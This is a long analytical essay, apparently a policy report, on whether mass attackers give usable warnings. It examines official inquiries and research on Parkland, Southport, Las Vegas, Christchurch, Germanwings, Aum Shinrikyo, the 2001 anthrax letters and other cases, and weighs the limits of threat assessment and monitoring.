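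We can infer more confidently from the individual cases that reports prevented attacks by some people who had weapons, a target and a date. The man with the photographs, for example, is hard to dismiss as a fantasist. But we can't tell from these cases how often reporting works.

A report also needs a competent response. Silva and Greene-Colozzi warn that an officer who receives a tip may check the suspect's criminal record, interview him and decide he is harmless because he has no record, even though many school shooters have none.

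### Parkland

On 14 February 2018, a 19-year-old former student killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland. Greene-Colozzi and colleagues used police files, court documents and press reports to reconstruct his social network. They identified 76 people who had encountered him, from relatives to strangers, and 97.4% of them had observed concerning behaviour or communications.

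Half of his family members and 34% of his peers had reported something about him. But few of the 76 people knew each other, so most had seen only part of his behaviour and could not compare it with what others had seen. His mother had linked many of them, but she died a few months before the shooting, as his threats were becoming more frequent.

The school had a threat assessment team, and the administrator who led it received reports about him. According to Greene-Colozzi and colleagues, the administrator lacked the training to assess the reports or to get the school, police and mental health services to share what they knew.

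The FBI also had a specific warning. Two days after the shooting, it acknowledged that someone close to the gunman had called its tip line on 5 January. The caller had described the gunman's guns, his desire to kill people and the possibility that he would attack a school. FBI staff should have sent this information to the Miami field office but never did.

Before the Parkland shooting, the authorities had received enough information to justify a serious investigation, and their main failures were in sharing and assessing it. A lack of legal power might still have limited what they could do, because Florida had no "red flag" law allowing a court to temporarily take guns from someone who appears dangerous. The state passed one the month after the shooting.

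### Southport

On 29 July 2024, Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, attacked a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, with a knife. He murdered three girls and injured ten other people. A public inquiry led by Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired judge, published its first-phase report on 13 April 2026. Doughty Street Chambers' *Southport Inquiry Phase One Report* quotes his conclusion that the attack "could have been and should have been prevented".

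The Southport inquiry's main finding was that no agency took responsibility for the risk. It also found that agencies had "repeatedly lost, diluted or poorly managed" essential information, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Southport inquiry finds “fundamental failure” by any organisation or multi agency arrangement*. GDN Online, relaying a BBC report, quotes the inquiry's description of a "merry-go-round of referrals, assessments, case-closures and hand-offs".

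The clearest missed opportunity came in March 2022, when Rudakubana was 15. According to Mersey Reporter, the inquiry found that police caught him on a bus with a knife and that he admitted wanting to stab someone. They did not arrest him or search his home. Carrying a knife and saying he wanted to use it was a much stronger sign than a criminal record or a violent remark alone. Police in England catch thousands of children with knives, but few of those children say they want to stab someone.

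Carrying a knife in public is an offence, so the police on that occasion, unlike the authorities in Florida, had the legal power to act but failed to use it. An arrest alone would probably not have prevented the attack, which took place 28 months later. A court would hardly have kept a 15-year-old in custody for that long for carrying a knife. Someone would have had to keep checking on him, which is unlikely when no agency accepts responsibility.

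Agencies also misjudged what they saw. 5 Essex Chambers' *Southport Inquiry's first Report published* (2026) lists misunderstandings about the attacker's autism and the handling of his online activity among the fundamental problems the inquiry identified. He had researched terrorist attacks and school shootings, but the inquiry found that agencies had shown only a "glancing interest" in this.

The categories British agencies used made this worse. Schools had referred the Southport attacker three times to Prevent, the government's programme to steer people away from terrorism, and officials closed the cases after finding no clear terrorist ideology. He was still dangerous, even though he was a poor fit for a counter-terrorism programme. *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance* (Merrick, 2026) reports that the gap persists. In October 2026 the inquiry heard that councils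 need guidance on people prone to violence, so that they don't have to decide whether someone is a potential terrorist.

The inquiry also blamed his parents, who had obstructed the agencies and failed to report his escalating behaviour. Sir Adrian found that if they had reported it, their son would not have been free on the day of the attack. Evidence from other cases would support a less confident claim, since police have failed to stop many attackers after receiving a report. But the inquiry had examined this case in detail, and a warning shortly before the attack would have been easier to act on than one two years earlier.

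Hindsight probably distorts the picture less here than usual, since the admission on the bus would have alarmed a reasonable person at the time.

### Do threat assessment programmes reduce violence?

No controlled study has shown that threat assessment programmes reduce mass attacks. The evidence for them comes mainly from foiled plots, the results of individual cases and studies of milder outcomes such as school discipline.

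The controlled comparison that Daviess cites measured suspensions, so it does not show that anyone was safer. The large Florida studies measure violence, but only among pupils whom a team assessed. Most of those pupils never attempted violence, and we can't tell how many would have done so if nobody had intervened.

Comparing people's behaviour before and after an assessment would make even an ineffective programme seem to work, because teams usually meet people at their worst, soon after a threat or an outburst, and many would calm down anyway. Comparing schools with and without teams can also mislead, since a school may have set up a team after a frightening incident or because it has money and good staff.

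A randomised trial would avoid these problems, but mass attacks are too rare for one to reliably detect an effect. Suppose the United States gave threat assessment teams to a randomly chosen half of its schools for ten years, and the teams halved the number of mass shootings there. At the recent rate of two or three school shootings a year, the schools without teams would have about 12 and those with teams about six. If the teams had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in four.

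Researchers could run useful trials of whether threat assessment reduces more common kinds of violence, such as serious assaults. If it did not, the claim that it prevents mass attacks would be harder to believe. A reduction in assaults would support that claim but not prove it, because the methods that calm an angry pupil may not work on someone who has spent a year preparing to kill.

Researchers can also test the separate steps that failed at Parkland and Southport. They could measure whether training makes pupils more likely to report a threat, or how often a report reaches someone with the power to act on it. They could also send invented case files to assessors and, without waiting for another attack, check whether the assessors recognise the dangerous ones.

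## Which attackers gave no usable warning?

The authorities had strong warnings before the Parkland and Southport attacks and mishandled them. After some other attacks, investigators searched for months and found little that anyone could have acted on. People often say that such attacks came "without warning", which can mean four different things, and better monitoring would help with only some of them.

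- No sign existed. The attacker told nobody and did nothing that would have struck an observer as odd. Monitoring can't find a sign that doesn't exist, although investigators can rarely prove that there was none.
- Only somebody who kept it confidential knew. A doctor may know that a patient is dangerously ill, for example. More monitoring would add little, because what matters is whether the doctor is free to speak and does so.
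- The sign looked like ordinary behaviour. People saw the attacker buy a rifle or book a hotel room and thought nothing of it. Monitoring could help by bringing several such sightings together, but it would also flag harmless people who had done the same things.
- Nobody recorded the sign. A colleague forgot an odd remark, or the attacker posted anonymously on a forum that the police didn't read. Monitoring could help most here, provided that somebody could pick out the remark and trace its author.

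One attack can fit several of these descriptions. Any of them might apply to the 203 shooters whom the Rockefeller researchers excluded from their sample because they found no documented signs.

### Las Vegas

On 1 October 2017, Stephen Paddock, aged 64, fired more than 1,000 rounds from the 32nd floor of a Las Vegas hotel into a crowd of over 22,000 at a music festival. He killed 58 people in about eleven minutes and then shot himself. Two of the wounded died years later.

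The Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department's *Criminal Investigative Report of the 1 October Mass Casualty Shooting* (2018) states that detectives found no motive, accomplice, manifesto or suicide note. They had followed 2,000 leads, collected 22,000 hours of video and served about 1,000 subpoenas, warrants and other legal demands.

The FBI then assembled a panel of specialists, who studied the evidence for almost a year. *Key Findings of the Behavioral Analysis Unit's Las Vegas Review Panel (LVRP)*, published in 2019, reports no evidence that Paddock told anyone of his intention or that anyone knew of it. The panel found "no single or clear motivating factor", but thought that he wanted to die because his health and finances were declining. It thought he also wanted infamy, perhaps influenced by the memory of his father, a bank robber who had been on the FBI's most-wanted list. These conclusions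 are plausible, but the panel had to infer them from what was known of Paddock's life, because he was dead and had kept his thoughts to himself.

Paddock never disclosed his intentions, as far as anyone knows, but his preparations left many traces. The police report says he bought more than 55 guns in the year before the attack, though its list dates only a little over 40 purchases to that year. He searched online for open-air concert venues, explosives and the tactics of Las Vegas SWAT teams. In August he reserved a room overlooking a music festival in Chicago, then cancelled it two days before he was due to arrive. In September he rented three apartments overlooking another festival in Las Vegas.

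His girlfriend saw more of this than anyone else. She helped him load magazines and set up targets in the desert, and she believed guns were his new hobby. During a hotel stay in early September, she watched him move from window to window, studying the future site of the attack from different angles. She thought this was strange, but he had often asked for rooms with a good view. Later that month he sent her to visit her family in the Philippines and wired her $150,000, which made her fear he was about to leave her.

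Anyone who knew about Paddock's guns, searches and hotel rooms would have had good reason to call the police, but nobody knew about all three. Each gun shop knew about its own sales, each hotel about its own bookings, and the search company about his queries. According to an Associated Press account carried by KSL, the police found no troubling behaviour that would have led to a call to law enforcement. Las Vegas therefore belongs mainly among the attacks whose signs looked ordinary. To catch Paddock, a system would have had to combine the private records of a great many gun owners and hotel guests.

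Paddock's doctor found him odd and unemotional and suspected bipolar disorder, but Paddock refused to discuss it and would not take antidepressants. The doctor had no diagnosis to report and no reason to think Paddock would hurt anyone.

The police concluded that Paddock committed no crime until he fired into the crowd. That is hard to reconcile with another finding in their report, that a laptop in his hotel room held several hundred images of child sexual abuse. The images are the only hint in the case that an unrelated offence could have exposed him, and the police were still investigating their source. If he had knowingly obtained them, he had committed a serious crime, and a search of his home over that crime might have uncovered his arsenal. But all the guns were legal, so officers might well have left them there.

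The FBI panel says that Paddock resembled other active shooters in many ways. Those shooters showed an average of 4.7 concerning behaviours each. Others had noticed his decline and some concerning behaviour, but did not think he was preparing an attack. The comparison does little to show that anyone could have identified him, because many men in their sixties are ill, irritable and losing money.

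### Christchurch

On 15 March 2019, Brenton Tarrant, a 28-year-old Australian, shot dead 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He had moved to the country in August 2017 and spent most of the next 18 months preparing. The government set up a Royal Commission to establish whether its agencies could have stopped him.

The Royal Commission of Inquiry's *Executive summary* states that the commission put detailed questions to 217 public agencies and found that ten held information about the attacker. The only item that referred to the attack was an email he sent to parliament's administrative staff, politicians and journalists eight minutes before he began shooting. The attack had just started by the time the parliamentary staff found the location in a 74-page attachment and told the police.

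The Royal Commission of Inquiry lists the other official traces, all fragmentary: he imported ballistic plates, used steroids and testosterone, and was injured when a gun went off in his flat in July 2018. The hospital that treated the injury did not tell the police. The commission thought that if the hospital had done so, officers would probably have asked whether he was fit to own a gun, but they would not have suspected terrorism.

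Members of the public had seen more. Some members of his rifle club noticed his unusual style of shooting and his remarks about large magazines. In January 2019 a witness noticed a drone flying over one of the mosques but did not report it. RNZ's *Christchurch terrorist originally planned attack for August* reports that his property manager met him by chance in a hardware shop and noticed four petrol containers in his trolley. The attacker said he was going hunting in a remote area. According to the Royal Commission of Inquiry, his mother and sister knew about his guns and racist views and worried about him, but did not know about the plan.

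He had also written about an Islamic school on a private far-right Facebook page, under the name Barry Harry Tarry. The comments mentioned his gym, where one member knew him as "Barry", so an officer who asked there would probably have identified him. A check would then have shown he had a firearms licence. The Royal Commission of Inquiry considered it "distinctly possible" that further investigation would have disrupted the attack. But the counter-terrorism professionals it consulted said the comments were unremarkable for the internet, and some doubted that an inquiry at the gym would have been proportionate.

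The commission nevertheless concluded that there was "no plausible way he could have been detected except by chance". It attributed this to his secrecy, the legal limits on the agencies, and their small capacity. It criticised the agencies for concentrating on Islamist terrorism without properly assessing other threats, but did not think this was why they had missed him.

The Royal Commission of Inquiry's conclusion is less final than it sounds, because the commission also says, with hindsight, that reports from the public would have offered the best chance of disrupting the attack. An agency may receive a tip-off by luck, but a government can make tip-offs more likely. In Britain, online reports from the public doubled in the first week of a 2018 campaign describing suspicious behaviour, though the commission does not say how many of those reports were useful.

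Whether behaviour looks ordinary also depends on who the person is. Many Muslims told the commission that people would probably have reported an identifiably Muslim man who acted as Tarrant did. The commission agreed that a public campaign before 2019 would probably have increased suspicion of Muslims, and so might have produced many false reports about the group Tarrant was planning to attack.

### Did Tarrant announce his plan?

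The Royal Commission of Inquiry thought Tarrant was very unlikely to leak his plans because he seemed to have no emotional need for close relationships, but it acknowledged that it could not reconstruct much of his online activity. Researchers at the University of Auckland have since challenged its account.

The Christchurch gunman posted publicly for five years before the attack, according to *Christchurch attacks 5 years on* (Wilson, Renner and colleagues, 2024). The team's earlier article, *Christchurch gunman discussed attacks online a year before carrying them out* (copy on the website of MCAC, a Maryland intelligence centre), reports that he used the anonymous message board 4chan to discuss attacking people of colour in significant places, including places of worship. It says he posted in March and August 2018 that he planned to carry out such an attack.

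One of these posts replied to users who wanted somebody to do something about mosques in New Zealand. Ilardi, Smith and colleagues (2024) quote it in *The 2019 Christchurch terror attack*: "I have a plan to stop it. Just hold on." They caution that being certain Tarrant wrote it would require seeing the original posts and more detail on how the researchers attributed them.

If he did write the posts, he leaked his intentions, and the authorities missed it because nobody connected the words to him. Better monitoring might then have mattered at Christchurch, but identifying him would still have been hard. The post named no date or building. An officer would have had to take it seriously on a board full of violent talk, then find an author who often used software that hid his location. Researchers have a much simpler task because they already know whose writing they are looking for.

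Wilson and his colleague Michal Dziwulski have since published their findings in a book, *He Told Us*. According to the University of Auckland's *Christchurch terror attack* (2026), Wilson thinks the commission also missed the significance of a trip to the coastal town of Akaroa, which he considers reconnaissance. In *Are Royal Commissions of Inquiry fit for purpose?* (2026), Rogers argues that the book would have changed the inquiry's outcome. Rogers objects that the inquiry considered only what agencies held, instead of what they should have known, and that it accepted Tarrant's account of his own posting.

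The objection about scope is a good one, because an agency might have been expected to have a file on a man even if none did. But whether a reasonable agency with the same laws and budget would have found the posts matters more than whether they existed, and Rogers does not show that it would have.

### Reading the signs backwards

Two teams have assessed Tarrant using TRAP-18, a checklist threat assessors use to judge the danger posed by a possible lone terrorist. It combines the eight warning behaviours introduced earlier, such as leakage and a burst of activity, with ten longer-term characteristics. Ilardi and colleagues found five of the eight warning behaviours in the 18 months before the attack. The table gives some of their evidence and shows who could have noticed it in time.

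| Warning behaviour | Evidence | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Steps along the pathway | Bought ten guns, practised often, flew a drone over a mosque | Gun sellers, club members and passers-by, each seeing a part |
| Fixation | Views so extreme that his mother feared for his mental health | His mother, his sister and online contacts |
| Identification with soldiers or attackers | Collected military gear and questioned a club member about his service | Sellers and the club member, who felt uncomfortable |
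| Burst of activity | Scouted mosques, made incendiary devices and wrote a manifesto in about ten weeks | Almost nobody |
| Sense of last resort | Called for immediate violence in the manifesto, sold his belongings | Buyers, who did not know why he was selling |

In *The Application of the Path to Intended Violence Model and the TRAP-18*, Allely, Wicks and McLaren found the same five behaviours in the last week alone. They traced his progress along the path to intended violence from a political grievance to thoughts of violence, and recommended both methods for assessing "individuals of concern" because they had worked so well in this case.

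One case is too little evidence for that recommendation. The assessors knew that Tarrant was a killer, and they relied partly on his manifesto and on planning documents recovered after the attack. The tools described his behaviour well, but they could have helped to prevent the attack only if somebody had first identified him as an individual of concern. Ilardi and colleagues also note that attackers show five warning behaviours on average. To interpret that figure, we would need to know how many a typical angry far-right gun owner shows. Ilardi and colleagues cite growing evidence that clusters of these behaviours distinguish attackers from other people, but a study of one attacker can't add to that evidence.

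Ilardi and colleagues' chronology is more useful than the count because it shows how late the clear signs came. They date the first known act that could have revealed the attacker's intention to 17 months after his arrival, when he scouted the mosques. Until then he had mostly bought legal equipment and learned to use it. Anyone waiting for an unmistakable act would have had about two months to stop him.

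### Germanwings

Doctors knew about Tarrant's injury and Paddock's mood but had no good reason to report either. In the Germanwings case, doctors knew about something much more serious.

On 24 March 2015, Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps. He killed himself and the other 149 people on board. In their final report a year later, France's air accident investigators, the BEA, found that a doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks before the crash and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. A psychiatrist had also prescribed him antidepressants. Neither doctor informed the aviation authorities, and Lubitz did not pass all his sick notes to the airline.

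German law punished doctors for breaking confidentiality unless they did so to avert an imminent danger. The BEA found that the law gave them no clear guidance on when a danger was great enough to justify disclosure. Lubitz also had strong reasons to hide his illness, since he could have lost his licence, his income and the career he had always wanted.

So far as the investigation showed, the doctors knew about the pilot's illness but not his plan. They did not need to predict a mass killing, because a pilot with a suspected psychosis should not fly, whatever he intends. The airline could have grounded him on medical grounds, and a harmless pilot would have lost some weeks of work. This makes the case for disclosure far stronger than it would be for a patient with the same diagnosis who is not responsible for other people's lives.

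Even here, disclosure can do harm, because pilots who expect their doctors to report them may stop seeing doctors, which would leave more of them flying while ill and untreated. The BEA therefore recommended both clearer rules on breaking confidentiality and better protection for pilots who lose their licences through illness. In Christchurch, where the danger was much less apparent, the Royal Commission of Inquiry favoured privacy. It thought that requiring health workers to report steroid use to the police, just in case a patient had a gun licence, would be hard to justify.

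Monitoring flight data or internet searches might also have caught Lubitz. On the outbound flight that morning, while the captain was out of the cockpit, he repeatedly set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, each time briefly. The flight recorder stored these settings, but nobody examines such data between two short flights. German prosecutors said that in the preceding days he had used a tablet to look up methods of suicide and the security of cockpit doors. Those searches would have meant little to anyone who didn't know that the user was a pilot whose doctor wanted him in hospital.

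### Are careful planners quieter?

Paddock, Tarrant and Lubitz all hid what they were doing, but most lone-actor terrorists seem to be much less careful. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 of them in the United States and Europe. Of these, 64% had told family or friends that they intended to take part in terrorism. Other people knew about the offender's extremist ideology in 79% of cases and about the grievance in 82%.

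In a 2018 study of 55 lone-actor terrorists, Bart Schuurman and colleagues also concluded that most were poor at keeping secrets and gave themselves away months or even years before an attack. Ilardi and colleagues cite this study and another, by Mark Hamm and Ramón Spaaij, for the claim that 80% to 90% of lone-actor terrorists leak. That range is higher than Gill's 64% probably because Schuurman and colleagues counted people who had revealed their motives or capabilities, which is much easier than revealing a plan. After Christchurch, Global News reported on a Canadian intelligence study that also found most extremists take close to a year to prepare for violence and show signs of it along the way.

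Gill's figures may exaggerate how much such people talk, because the study included people convicted of planning attacks that never took place, and talkative plotters are easier to catch. Unrecorded disclosures would have the opposite effect. Many harmless people also talk about hurting others, as the later survey by Clemmow and colleagues indicates.

Disciplined planners probably leak their plans less often, but the evidence is partly circular, because people call a planner disciplined when nothing leaked. None of these studies reports a fair test, which would measure discipline some other way, such as by how long an attacker prepared or whether he encrypted his files, and then compare leakage.

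Allely and colleagues cite research by Lankford and colleagues which found that the most lethal mass shooters had shown more warning signs than active shooters in general, and that people had reported them to the police more often. The difference may partly reflect the closer scrutiny that follows a worse attack, but the finding still counts against the idea that killing many people requires unusual secrecy.

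Tarrant's case offers better evidence that careful planning makes people quieter, because it shows one man's behaviour changing over time. As his preparations advanced in mid-2018, according to Ilardi and colleagues, he left a far-right Facebook group, deleted 134 Facebook friends and stopped donating to far-right organisations. Later, to avoid drawing attention, he stopped going to the gym. A monitor that ranked people by how extreme their recent posts were would have lowered his ranking just as he became more dangerous. Treating silence as a warning sign would not work either, since people often leave online groups because they have lost interest.

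He was also not always careful. While the police were considering his application for a firearms licence, he opened an auction account called "Kiwi14words", a reference to a white supremacist slogan, and he later used it to buy gun magazines. The Royal Commission of Inquiry describes such lapses as limited. They suggest that even a careful attacker who belongs to a movement may want its members to recognise him. Paddock belonged to no movement and had no known audience, which may be why investigators found no similar lapse.

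Careful planners can avoid telling anyone their intentions, but they still have to get weapons, learn to use them and choose a target. Those steps are therefore more reliable signs than what planners say, although for a shooting they can be almost entirely legal and common. Paddock and Tarrant both bought their guns legally. An attacker seeking a rare pathogen or a controlled chemical would have fewer innocent explanations.

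## Do the findings hold for far deadlier attacks?

The shooters who killed the most people in the United States gave more warning than other shooters did. Lankford and colleagues compared the perpetrators of the 15 deadliest public mass shootings between March 1998 and February 2018, from Columbine to Parkland, with the FBI's 63 active shooters. The 15 shootings killed between 9 and 58 people each. If the pattern holds for larger attacks, somebody planning to kill thousands might be even easier to notice. But very few people have ever attempted a catastrophic attack, and the evidence on attacks deadlier than these shootings comes from a handful of poisonings and plots.

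### The 15 deadliest shootings

| Before the attack | 15 deadliest shootings | FBI's active shooters | FBI's, minus possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker revealed violent thoughts or intentions | 87% | 56% | 52% |
| Attacker revealed an interest in mass killing | 80% | No data | No data |
| Police had reports of concerning behaviour | 80% | 41% | 34% |
| Police had reports of an interest in killing | 47% | No data | No data |
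| Attacker got all the guns legally | 80% | 90% | 93% |

Seven of the 15 shootings may also be in the FBI's sample, so Lankford and colleagues removed them to get the last column. The subtraction is correct only if all seven were in the sample and the FBI classified them the same way.

There are only fifteen cases, but chance alone does not explain the gap well. If the deadliest shooters were no more likely than the others to reveal violent intentions, a difference as large as 87% versus 52% would occur about one time in fifty. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one in reports to the police even less often.

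A bigger worry is that famous attacks receive closer scrutiny, which can uncover warnings that would otherwise be missed. Before the Sandy Hook school shooting of 2012, somebody told the police that the gunman was threatening to kill his mother and children at the school, and the police replied that there was nothing they could do. Neither of the official reports from 2013 and 2014 mentioned this, and it became public only when the FBI released its files in 2017. Five years after a shooting with two deaths, few people would still be looking for such warnings.

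Lankford and colleagues also classified some cases generously. They counted the Charleston church gunman as reported to the police because officers had arrested him for drug possession and trespassing, although nobody had told them of his plan. They counted the Red Lake gunman because his grandfather, a police officer, would have known about his threats. In the Fort Hood case, they counted emails to an extremist preacher that the FBI had obtained through surveillance, not from a public report. If these three cases are treated as unreported, the share reported to the police falls from 80% to 60%. That is still well above 34%, but with so few cases the difference is no longer statistically clear. The FBI's figure might also fall if someone examined its cases as strictly.

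The paper doesn't mention any attempt to keep the people classifying the evidence from knowing which attacks were the deadliest. But it quotes the evidence for every case, so readers can disagree with particular classifications, which isn't possible with the FBI's anonymous totals.

A *Washington Post* analysis points to a smaller difference. According to The Day's *Attackers in 7 of 2023's deadliest mass killings showed warning signs* (2023), in at least seven of that year's ten deadliest mass killings, the attackers' earlier behaviour had worried relatives, acquaintances or the police. That is close to the 76% the U.S. Secret Service found for mass attackers in general. The *Post* relied on news reports, some very recent, so it may have missed signs that emerged later.

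Lankford and colleagues suggest that the deadliest shooters leaked more because they planned longer. Nearly all of them had planned for at least six months, compared with about 18% of the FBI's shooters. This is the part of the study most relevant to catastrophic attacks, which would usually need long preparation. As a rough illustration, suppose half of attackers who plan for ten months leak, and the risk of leaking is the same every month. Then 81% of those who plan for two years would leak, and 19% of those who plan for three months.

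But the monthly risk is unlikely to be constant. Leakage often comes either years before an attack or in the last few days before it, and people capable of two years' disciplined work may also be better at keeping quiet. Death tolls also depend on how crowded the place was, how quickly the police arrived and how well the gunman could shoot, so a high toll doesn't always reflect more elaborate planning. We cannot learn from a study of shootings how somebody would behave while trying to make a biological weapon.

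### Oregon, 1984

The Rajneeshees were followers of an Indian guru, Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune on a ranch in Oregon. In the autumn of 1984, some of them contaminated salad bars with salmonella at ten restaurants in the nearby town of The Dalles. They wanted to keep local people from voting in a county election that the group hoped to win. The poisoning made 751 people ill, though nobody died. It is one of the few cases in which a group has made hundreds of people ill by using a biological agent on the public, though it was not a catastrophic attack.

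The group had given plenty of reason for suspicion. It was openly feuding with the county over land use, and it had brought in thousands of homeless people who might vote for its candidates. That August, two county commissioners had fallen ill after members gave them water at the ranch, and one had gone to hospital.

Even after the outbreak, the authorities did not recognise it as an attack. Török, Tauxe and colleagues reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1997 that investigators had considered deliberate contamination early on but set the idea aside, partly because nobody had claimed responsibility and they knew of no similar incident. In February 1985 an Oregon congressman, James Weaver, accused the group in the House of Representatives, but he had no proof. Police searched the ranch only after the guru publicly accused his own former deputies of the poisoning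 and other crimes that September. They found a laboratory with a matching strain.

The signs before the Oregon attack were visible but hard to interpret. Hostility to a county government and an aggressive election campaign are legal, and the commissioners' illness could have been a coincidence. Suspecting a small, unpopular religious group of poisoning on that evidence would have looked like prejudice, and it would have been prejudice in the case of most such groups.

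### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement led by Shoko Asahara, had killed people for years before its best-known attack. In November 1989, members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and baby son. Police found an Aum badge in the family's home but did not solve the case until 1995.

The movement next tried to kill on a large scale and failed. It tried to spread anthrax in 1993, but outsiders learned of this only in 1995, according to Saathoff (2023) in *Insider Threat Behaviors in the Anthrax Mailings of 2001*. Neighbours had complained about the smell from its Tokyo building. A failed attack can be a valuable precursor because it shows what the attackers want to do while they are still dangerous, but only if someone recognises it as an attack.

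In June 1994, members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a land dispute involving the group. Eight people eventually died. The police suspected a local man who had called for help and whose wife was among the most badly injured. Within weeks, people living near one of the movement's compounds complained of fumes. Police later found traces of sarin there, and a national newspaper reported the discovery on 1 January 1995.

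By March the police were preparing to raid the movement over another kidnapping. On 20 March, members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, partly to disrupt the raid. The attack killed at least 13 people and injured thousands. The police had already linked the group to serious crimes, including the possible manufacture of sarin, but had moved too slowly.

The reasons were partly institutional. Japanese law strongly protected religious organisations, and the police forces of different prefectures were each investigating part of the case. Authorities also failed to imagine such an attack, since no private group had previously used a nerve agent on a city. Staff of a US Senate subcommittee reported in 1995 that American agencies had not treated the movement as a threat either, although it was seeking equipment in the United States.

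Mass attackers' records offer little evidence of escalation. Aum is the clearest example of it here, but investigators would have learned much more from the group's pattern of kidnapping, murder and chemical traces than from individual members' petty crimes.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), five people died and another 17 fell ill. Investigators concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case.

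If the anthrax suspect was guilty, few attackers have alarmed people so much beforehand. In the summer of 2000, he told a counsellor that he had mixed a poison and taken it to a young woman's soccer match, intending to use it if she lost. Gulf News' *Clues to US anthrax suspect's mental state found* reports that the counsellor immediately told the head of her clinic, the local police and a psychiatrist who had treated him. She said the police told her they could do nothing because she did not have the woman's surname or address.

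A man who worked with lethal organisms had disclosed a specific plan to kill a woman with poison. The person who heard it reported it, as threat assessors ask bystanders to do. The police were right that they could not warn a woman they could not identify, but they could have asked where the man worked. If the laboratory had learned of the report, it could have stopped him handling anthrax without having to prove a crime.

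Saathoff, a psychiatrist who led a panel that studied Ivins's records at a federal judge's request, describes many earlier warning signs. As a student, Ivins had fired guns in university buildings and taken a starter pistol to his thesis defence. He had also broken into sorority houses, vandalised the property of people who he felt had wronged him, and harassed a former colleague for decades. Most of these acts were crimes or nearly so, but none had kept him out of the laboratory.

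Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ivins emailed the former colleague that he expected a large biological attack and was ready for it. The first anthrax letters had already been mailed, but the public did not yet know. When the FBI later asked members of a microbiologists' society whether they suspected anybody, she named him. Saathoff recalls that about 40,000 requests went out and only she replied, and says that investigators did not follow up on her information until later.

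Suspicion also fell on an innocent man. The Department of Justice acknowledges that many people contacted the FBI about Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same laboratory. He knew how an attack by post might work, but people in biological defence often prepared such scenarios for training. He had also repeatedly obtained an antibiotic used against anthrax because he had a persistent infection. The FBI eventually ruled him out because he had never had access to the rooms holding the batch of anthrax that it considered the source of the spores. According to Saathoff, the government paid him almost $6 million.

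#### What the behavioural panel found

The panel published its findings in March 2011. CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2011), summarising a *Los Angeles Times* report, quotes the panel as saying the attacks "could have been anticipated—and prevented." According to Ryan's *2001 Anthrax Attacks Were Preventable* (2011), the panel found that anyone who had pursued Ivins's medical records would have discovered behaviour that disqualified him from his job. CBS News reports that the records began in 1978, two years before the Army hired him.

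Ivins had even signed a form in 1980 that allowed officials to read his mental health records, Saathoff says, but nobody read them. Nor did the Army try to interview the psychologists and counsellors who had seen him. His own doctor later certified that he was fit to return to dangerous work, largely in words Ivins had suggested. Saathoff recommends using an independent doctor for this, because a patient's own doctor has a relationship to protect.

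His colleagues, however, considered him eccentric but likeable, and he played the keyboard in church. Saathoff thinks that decades of familiarity made it hard for them to imagine him as the attacker. According to the New York Sun's *Despite Demons, Ivins Stayed At High-Security Lab*, Ivins kept his job because of privacy concerns, bureaucratic loopholes and, later, the needs of the criminal investigation.

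The panel's claim about prevention is persuasive in a limited sense, because a proper check would probably have kept this man away from anthrax whether or not he was going to send it to anyone. Such a check would not require a psychological profile of the typical bioterrorist, and according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), no member of the panel believed that one exists.

#### Was Ivins the attacker?

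The panel did not try to answer this question. Saathoff says it began from the government's conclusion that Ivins was solely responsible. Hindsight could therefore have biased its reading of his records. Saathoff had also advised the FBI during the investigation. The Hospitalist criticises this kind of double role, citing guidelines that warn psychologists who work with the police about unintended bias. It also warns that Ivins's distasteful behaviour may convince some readers of his guilt.

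The scientific evidence linking the letters to a flask in his laboratory is weaker than the government first suggested. PBS Frontline's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* (2014) describes two critical reviews. In 2011, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences found that the evidence did not definitively show that the spores came from the flask. In 2014, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out that the FBI never ran the experiments its own team had recommended in 2007 to test whether the same genetic mutations could have arisen elsewhere.

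The criticism has limits. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) found that the genetic tests were generally validated, though the FBI had no common framework to standardise them. The FBI replied that it had complete confidence in the results and had never relied on them alone. Its other evidence included Ivins's unexplained late hours in the laboratory before each mailing and his misleading statements to investigators. His lawyer, Paul Kemp, said the government had proved only "some unexplained overtime".

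The evidence points to Ivins more than to anybody else known, but his guilt remains in doubt. If he was innocent, the counsellor and the former colleague were right that he was alarming but wrong about this crime, and the real attacker may have given no sign at all. The case would then count against the idea that attackers can be identified in advance, instead of supporting it.

### Cologne

On 12 June 2018, German police arrested a Tunisian man, Sief Allah H., in Cologne. They found that he had made the poison ricin, which he intended to use with a bomb. An August 2018 account by the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes how he came to the authorities' attention.

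In the autumn of 2017 he had twice tried to reach Syria, probably to join the Islamic State, but got no further than Turkey. In December he reported his passport lost. City officials told the police, because people who have visited a conflict zone sometimes try to replace passports that contain incriminating stamps. In January his wife said he had assaulted her three times. The police ordered him out of their flat for at least ten days, but she later withdrew the complaint. At some point a member of the public reported that he seemed to sympathise with the Islamic State.

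The decisive sign came in the spring, when a foreign intelligence service noticed suspicious online purchases. The Combating Terrorism Center identifies the service as British, while the Jamestown Foundation's *Foiled Ricin Plot Raises Specter of More Sophisticated IS-Inspired Attacks* identifies it as American. German agencies tapped his phone, watched him around the clock and arrested him within weeks. A court later sentenced him to ten years in prison, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *German Court Hands Tunisian 10-Year Sentence for Ricin Bomb Plot* reports.

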